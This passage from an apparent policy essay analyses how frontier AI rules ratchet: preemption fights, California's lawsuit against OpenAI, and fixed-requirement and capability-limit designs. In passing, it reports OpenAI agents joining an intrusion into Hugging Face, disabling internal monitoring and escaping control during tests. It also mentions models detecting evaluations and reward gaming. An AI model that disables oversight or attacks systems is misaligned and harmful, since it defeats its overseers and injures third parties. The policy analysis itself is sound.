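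Developers would have much less to comply with if Congress preempted (overrode) these laws. In 2025, supporters of preemption put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That November they tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and 36 state attorneys general objected in a letter described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

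President Trump then acted alone, ordering the Justice Department on December 11, 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

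Proposals in Congress have become steadily narrower. On June 4, 2026, House members released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

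In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would preserve any state law stricter than the federal one.

None of this has passed as of early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and take over in January. Governors of both parties have asked Congress to leave the states room to regulate how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

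The rewrite could leave developers worse off than the deal offered in June. A company might accept federal audits in exchange for relief from a dozen state laws. If Congress keeps the federal duties but lets stricter state laws stand, the company would still be audited and would get much less in return. This wouldn't be ratcheting, because the cause would be an election rather than the company's willingness to accept audits. It would be a good reason to put the federal duties and the relief from state laws in the same statute.

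### What companies asked for after winning a concession

Legislators who give way to companies can also wonder whether that will end the matter. On the American evidence, it usually doesn't.

Opponents of SB 1047 won a veto in September 2024, and by the following summer the industry's allies were asking Congress to block all state AI laws for a decade. Legislators weakened SB 53 in 2025, and within three months supporters of preemption were pursuing it through the defense bill and the White House. New York cut back the RAISE Act in March 2026, and in June the House draft proposed freezing it along with other state AI laws.

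In each case a concession came first and a larger request followed, but the concessions probably didn't cause the requests. Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress five weeks after the SB 1047 veto, which made the federal government a much better place for opponents of state regulation to take their case. Those opponents had also wanted more than a veto from the start. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on December 1 that the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not." A weaker law in one state doesn't meet that demand, so the group has good reason to keep asking.

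Supporters of preemption also reduced their demands after refusals. They lost the vote on a 10-year ban, then sought a three-year freeze, then a bar on new rules in three areas. Under ratcheting, they would have asked for more after each success, and they had few successes at the federal level.

Colorado is the strongest example of firms demanding more after a partial concession. Legislators had already delayed the state's AI law from February to June 2026. Before it took effect, xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." After first granting a delay, the state had conceded most of the law's substance under pressure. But xAI may not have been among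 the companies that wanted the delay, and it might have sued just as readily if the law had started on time.

Companies also differ in what they ask for. OpenAI supported California's two laws on auditors, while the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, opposed them as a step toward fragmented rules. OpenAI also called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Later that month, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump to endorse a federal approach that favors self-regulation. These positions are compatible if a company wants one set of national rules and cares less about who writes it. Legislators may struggle to tell which request to treat as the real one.

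### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it hadn't secured.

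The pressure on OpenAI rose quickly, from an investigation announced in September to a subpoena on September 30 and a lawsuit less than seven weeks later. OpenAI's compliance didn't cause this escalation, because Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its servers, and the state would have had reason to investigate even if OpenAI had said nothing. The suit also relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which applied to OpenAI long before SB 53.

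Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but the court might count violations differently. Bonta's request for court orders matters more because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests models, which no American law on frontier AI does today.

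The suit is relevant to the disclosure penalty. Bonta used OpenAI's own statements against it, including its October report that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that not publishing such reports is safer. But Bonta also faulted OpenAI for telling the public about only 27 of the incidents, so publishing less is risky too.

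OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found. Bonta could answer that the other labs' agents didn't spend two and a half days attacking another company. But if California never acts against a developer that had similar incidents and published less about them, other companies may conclude that being candid makes the state more likely to act against them, whatever Bonta's reasons were.

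## Ways to fix frontier AI requirements in advance

A developer that complies with today's rules still can't tell what governments will ask for next year. A fixed-requirement regime would set out in advance what a developer must do, for how long, and how the requirement may change. It would include a reopening clause specifying who may change a requirement early and on what evidence.

### Six designs

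| Design | What it fixes | Who can reopen it, and on what evidence | Cause of ratcheting it removes | Cause it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level fixed for a term | The requirement, until the term ends | Nobody before the end; then the regulator, on any evidence | New demands during the term | The regulator can use what it has learned about costs at renewal |
| If-then commitment | A capability threshold and the duty that follows | Whoever runs the tests, on the results | Demands that exploit a developer's willingness | Developers gain by looking less capable |
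| Scheduled tightening | The size and date of each increase | Nobody, unless the schedule has a reopening clause | Surprise, and the reason to hide ability | New demands after the last scheduled step |
| Formal procedure with a cost test | The way requirements change | The regulator, on proof that the benefit justifies the cost | Increases with little benefit | A cheaper method makes the next increase easier to justify |
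| Safe harbor, or exemption for released models | The treatment of past disclosures or products | Usually the regulator, on evidence of serious danger | Penalties for candor, or new duties on old models | Demands on the next model |
| Contract that both parties must amend | Every term, until the contract expires | Both parties together, for any reason | One-sided changes | Pressure outside the contract and at renewal |

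Suppose a regulator requires one safety test for each new model and promises not to change that requirement for three years. A developer can then run the test quickly and cheaply without prompting the regulator to add a second one the next month. Near the end of the three years, though, the developer has a reason to make testing look slow and expensive, just as British utilities had a reason to delay savings before a price review.

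Under an if-then commitment, a developer's duties depend on what its model can do, not on how readily it accepted earlier duties. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until the model has stronger protection against theft and misuse. But a low test score now saves the developer money, as low output did for the students stuffing envelopes, so the design works better when outsiders run the tests.

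Tightening requirements on a fixed schedule avoids this problem because the increase doesn't depend on the developer's results. The risk is that dangerous models may arrive before the stricter requirements take effect.

A cost test, like the one in the American backfit rule for nuclear plants, can create a ratchet effect of its own. Suppose a second safety test would prevent harm worth $3 million but cost $4 million, so the regulator can't require it. If one developer finds a way to run the test for $2 million and reports this, the regulator can then require it. The public gains, but the developer would have been better off not reporting the saving. A regulator could reduce the problem by promising to ignore a developer's own savings for a few years.

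Safe harbors and exemptions protect what a developer has already done. Developers replace their models within months, so an exemption for released models is worth much less to them than the "No Surprises" assurances were to a timber company with a long-term plan. Such an exemption also rewards developers for rushing models out before a deadline. At least one leading developer isn't asking for the broadest kind of safe harbor. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes Dario Amodei's view that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness.

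A contract that can change only if both parties agree gives the clearest protection against new demands while it lasts. The customer can still leave, or apply pressure by other means as the Pentagon did to Anthropic, and either party can reopen any term at each renewal.

### Change clauses in AI laws

The EU's AI Act combines several of these designs. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses large-scale risks. Article 51 lets the European Commission change that number if technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, leave it behind the state of the art. The article doesn't list ease of compliance as a reason for a change. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six.

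However, the threshold determines who has duties, not how heavy they are. A developer above it can still face new interpretations, such as the AI Office's stricter reading of the code of practice in July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable under criteria listed in an annex. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

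The Act gives developers of older general-purpose models extra time to comply but doesn't exempt them, and they will probably have retired many of those models before the deadline. High-risk systems already on the market are closer to exempt, because most of the rules for them apply only if their design changes significantly. That gives a company a reason to leave an old system alone, even when a redesign would make it safer.

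California's SB 53 gives officials less power to change the rules. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology. It must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. But the department can only make recommendations to the legislature, and a California law normally takes effect the January after it passes, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would probably bind developers in 2028. The review covers only the definitions, and legislators can add new duties at any time without having to provide evidence for them.

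#### Developers' own frameworks

Safety frameworks that developers write for themselves are the easiest to change. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting a trust that appoints some of the directors. The policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, but OpenAI must publicly announce when it uses the clause. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short.

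SB 53 makes frameworks partly enforceable. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The state can therefore penalize a developer for breaking a promise, but not for withdrawing one or never making it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own policy. This lets a company make further promises in its own policy that the state can't enforce under SB 53. Nuclear operators have a similar reason to be careful about what they put in writing.

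### How fast a fixed rule ages

The main objection to fixing requirements in advance is that AI is improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that the length of task AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

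| How long the requirement stays fixed | Growth in task length at that rate |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | 100 times |
| 5 years | 100,000 times |

Nobody can know whether the trend will last five years, but a regulator that copied the five-year term of British price controls would be taking a large risk that it will.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests like METR's favor tasks with clear right answers and overstate what AI can do in messy real work. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that its models finish 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If Naam is right, a rule about AI's effects on employment might become outdated fairly slowly. But regulators usually define dangerous capabilities by test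 results, and some of the most worrying capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network, are easy to score. Rules about those capabilities would still become outdated roughly as fast as METR's trend implies.

Thresholds based on computing power are already partly out of date because developers have learned to get more out of each operation. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than that to train, and many took far fewer. Some very capable models may therefore fall outside the definition, so a requirement can weaken even when its threshold stays the same.

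### The proposal for evolving capability limits

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a common limit based partly on a different metric, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to cross the limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives scores on OpenAI's main test, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

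In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers this a better guide than computing power alone, because much of AI's progress comes from greater efficiency.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out two broader principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that limits should be set on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that these should evolve as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

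This is an if-then commitment whose backers expect its limits to loosen. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that the limits "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases." A developer that builds better monitoring would be allowed to go further, which is the reverse of ratcheting.

The standard for safeguards could still rise. A developer might pass the monitoring test and then learn it must also improve its security. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman named monitorability but didn't say who would judge it, and they acknowledged that interpreting the standards would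 "inevitably require some degree of judgment." Unless the companies settle these points first, nobody will be able to tell whether a later demand is new.

#### Problems with the yardstick

Perplexity scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and perplexity averages a model's errors over them. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with errors that add up to 900. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, they score 0.90 and 0.75. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Averaging over characters would fix the token problem, but developers would still need shared test data, and OpenAI's test data comes from its private code.

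Pachocki had listed other weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. For example, letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, developed that point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the second, reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems and write code. IT之家 reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using an index that combines results from many capability tests.

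| Model | Perplexity (logarithmic scale) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan works for a competitor, but the pattern is clear in OpenAI's own scores.

Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that limiting perplexity alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach models to maximize their scores. Such a limit might also hold back models that behave better. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan cautioned that such scores are becoming harder to interpret because models are getting better at noticing when they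 are being tested.

Kaplan would combine several safeguards, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. This would make a limit harder to game but easier to tighten. If failing any one of five tests triggers a duty, a regulator can raise the requirement by adding a sixth, without changing any published number. A regime based on this approach would have to fix the list of tests in advance, as well as the passing scores.

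### Fixing the procedure instead of the level

If every level goes out of date, a regulator could leave the level open and fix only the procedure for changing it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) makes a related case for flexibility, advising governments to begin with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and to write more specific rules as they learn. Specific rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage companies to tick boxes.

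Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and they accept that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions don't hold. Large developers can probably afford the lawyers and delays. But the ratchet effect depends on what developers expect. If a rich company expects "safe and secure" to mean whatever it has just managed to do, it still has a reason to do less.

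A fixed procedure for changing requirements can reduce the fear that compliance will lead to stricter demands, if it limits the reasons for a change. The EU's clause does this by tying a new computing threshold to technical progress. Requiring only public notice and a hearing would not help, because the regulator could still raise the requirement on the grounds that compliance had turned out to be cheap.

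The procedure also has to keep up with the technology. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 1.8 to 3.2 times in the three to six months the Parliament and governments would take to consider a new EU threshold. Officials facing a dangerous model would be tempted to skip the procedure and ask the developer for a favor, as the US government did when it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The procedure therefore needs an emergency route. Emergency measures need an expiry date, because officials may otherwise use that route for everything.

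A waiting period gives any procedure time to work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes one of them as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the responsible agency could extend the wait.

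The power to extend the waiting period lets the agency reopen a requirement that was fixed in advance. Unless the law specifies what evidence the agency needs and how long an extension can last, the agency may treat a developer's willingness to wait 60 days without complaint as evidence that it can wait 120. Requiring the agency to identify an unresolved test result before granting an extension would remove most of that risk.

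Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough and which research is exempt. The criticism is fair, because outsiders can't rely much on a promise that only the company making it can check or reopen.

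### When a model crosses the threshold early

Suppose the best AI models can complete 25-hour tasks, and a new law sets a threshold of 200 hours. Officials expect task lengths to double every seven months, which would put models at the threshold in month 21. They therefore require every frontier developer, from month 24, to run two more safety tests and protect its model weights better. These duties cost each developer $1 million a month in total. If task lengths double every 3.6 months instead, a model crosses the threshold in month 11.

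One version of the law has no reopening clause. The other lets the regulator start the duties early, for all developers, once two independent testers confirm that any model has passed 200 hours. The regulator must give 60 days' notice and can't add duties that aren't in the schedule. If the testers need a month to confirm this, the duties begin in month 14.

| | No reopening clause | Reopening clause |
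|---|---|---|
| Stricter duties begin | Month 24 | Month 14 |
| Time between crossing and duties | 13 months | 3 months |
| Growth in task length during that time | About 13 times | About 1.9 times |
| Most the leading developer could save by hiding its result | Nothing | $10 million |

Without the clause, the developer knows exactly what the law will require, but the government probably won't wait 13 months to act. It may ask the leading developer to run the extra tests voluntarily, and the law wouldn't limit what the government asked for after that. A rigid promise could therefore lead to the informal demands it was supposed to prevent.

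With the clause, the increase is based on evidence, and the developer knows its size and trigger in advance. But the clause also gives developers a new reason to hide their models' abilities. The leading developer could save up to $10 million by making its model look weaker until month 24. However, the duties start for everyone when any model crosses the threshold, so hiding works only until a rival's model crosses it. If that happens two months after the leader's model crosses, the saving falls to $2 million. Independent testers would make hiding even harder.

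A fair clause would also delay the duties if models improved more slowly than expected, for example if the best ones could complete only 100-hour tasks by month 24.

### Why companies might want binding rules

Formal models of AI regulation suggest that companies can gain from a binding standard because it lets them rely on one another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a developer and an adapting firm. Suppose their product earns 4 for each unit of safety, they split the revenue equally, and adding x units of safety costs a company x². With no standard, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each company makes a profit of 3.

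If the regulator requires the adapting firm alone to deliver 1.8 units, the developer can leave all the work to the firm. The developer then earns 3.6, the firm earns 0.36, and safety falls. If the regulator instead requires 2 units from the developer and 4 in the finished product, each company adds 2 and earns 4. Each company would have liked to do more in exchange for the other doing more, and the standard commits both to it.

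The regulator in this model sets its standard only once, so it can't ratchet. But the same numbers show why companies would want it to commit to that standard. If it raised the standard for the finished product to 5 after the developer had done its part, the adapting firm would have to add 3 units. The firm would comply because it would still earn 1, but it would have been better off with no standard. A firm that expected this would oppose a law that could have benefited everyone.

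In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let developers decide whether to bind themselves to safety commitments. In their model of a race, a reckless developer moves faster than a careful one but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers as a group do better with caution once the chance of disaster exceeds a third, but competition keeps them reckless until that chance reaches about 78 percent.

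Punishing all recklessness helps at some levels of risk but does harm at lower ones, and regulators may not know how high the risk is. Han and colleagues therefore propose letting developers pledge to be careful and punishing only those that break the pledge. They find that this improves safety where it is needed without suppressing useful risk-taking elsewhere. The scheme also protects against ratcheting, because a developer can refuse a larger pledge without penalty.

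But in their model, a disaster harms only the reckless developer, which loses its own gains. A disaster at a frontier developer could hurt many people who had no part in the race, so a government would have much more reason to restrain developers that refuse to pledge.

### Promises that a later legislature can break

In the United States, as in most democracies, a legislature can rarely bind its successors. Congress could pass a carefully designed reopening clause in 2027 and repeal it in 2029, or lose interest in the bargain even sooner. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders, whose party takes control of Congress in January, have joined calls for an AI bill. A waiting period wouldn't satisfy all of them. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders,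 responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

A contract can't stop Congress from changing the law, but it can make the government pay for doing so. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress withdrew favorable accounting rules that regulators had promised them by contract. A developer could ask for similar protection against new testing duties imposed before a certain date. That might work when a government customer wants a developer to invest in a special product. It would be hard to defend for general safety rules, because taxpayers could end up compensating a developer for a law passed after its model caused an accident.

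State legislatures can also add requirements. In another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. States could then act quickly when Congress didn't, which matters if capabilities double every few months. But a developer that accepted a fixed federal requirement could still face new requirements from any of the 50 states, because none of them would have promised not to add more.
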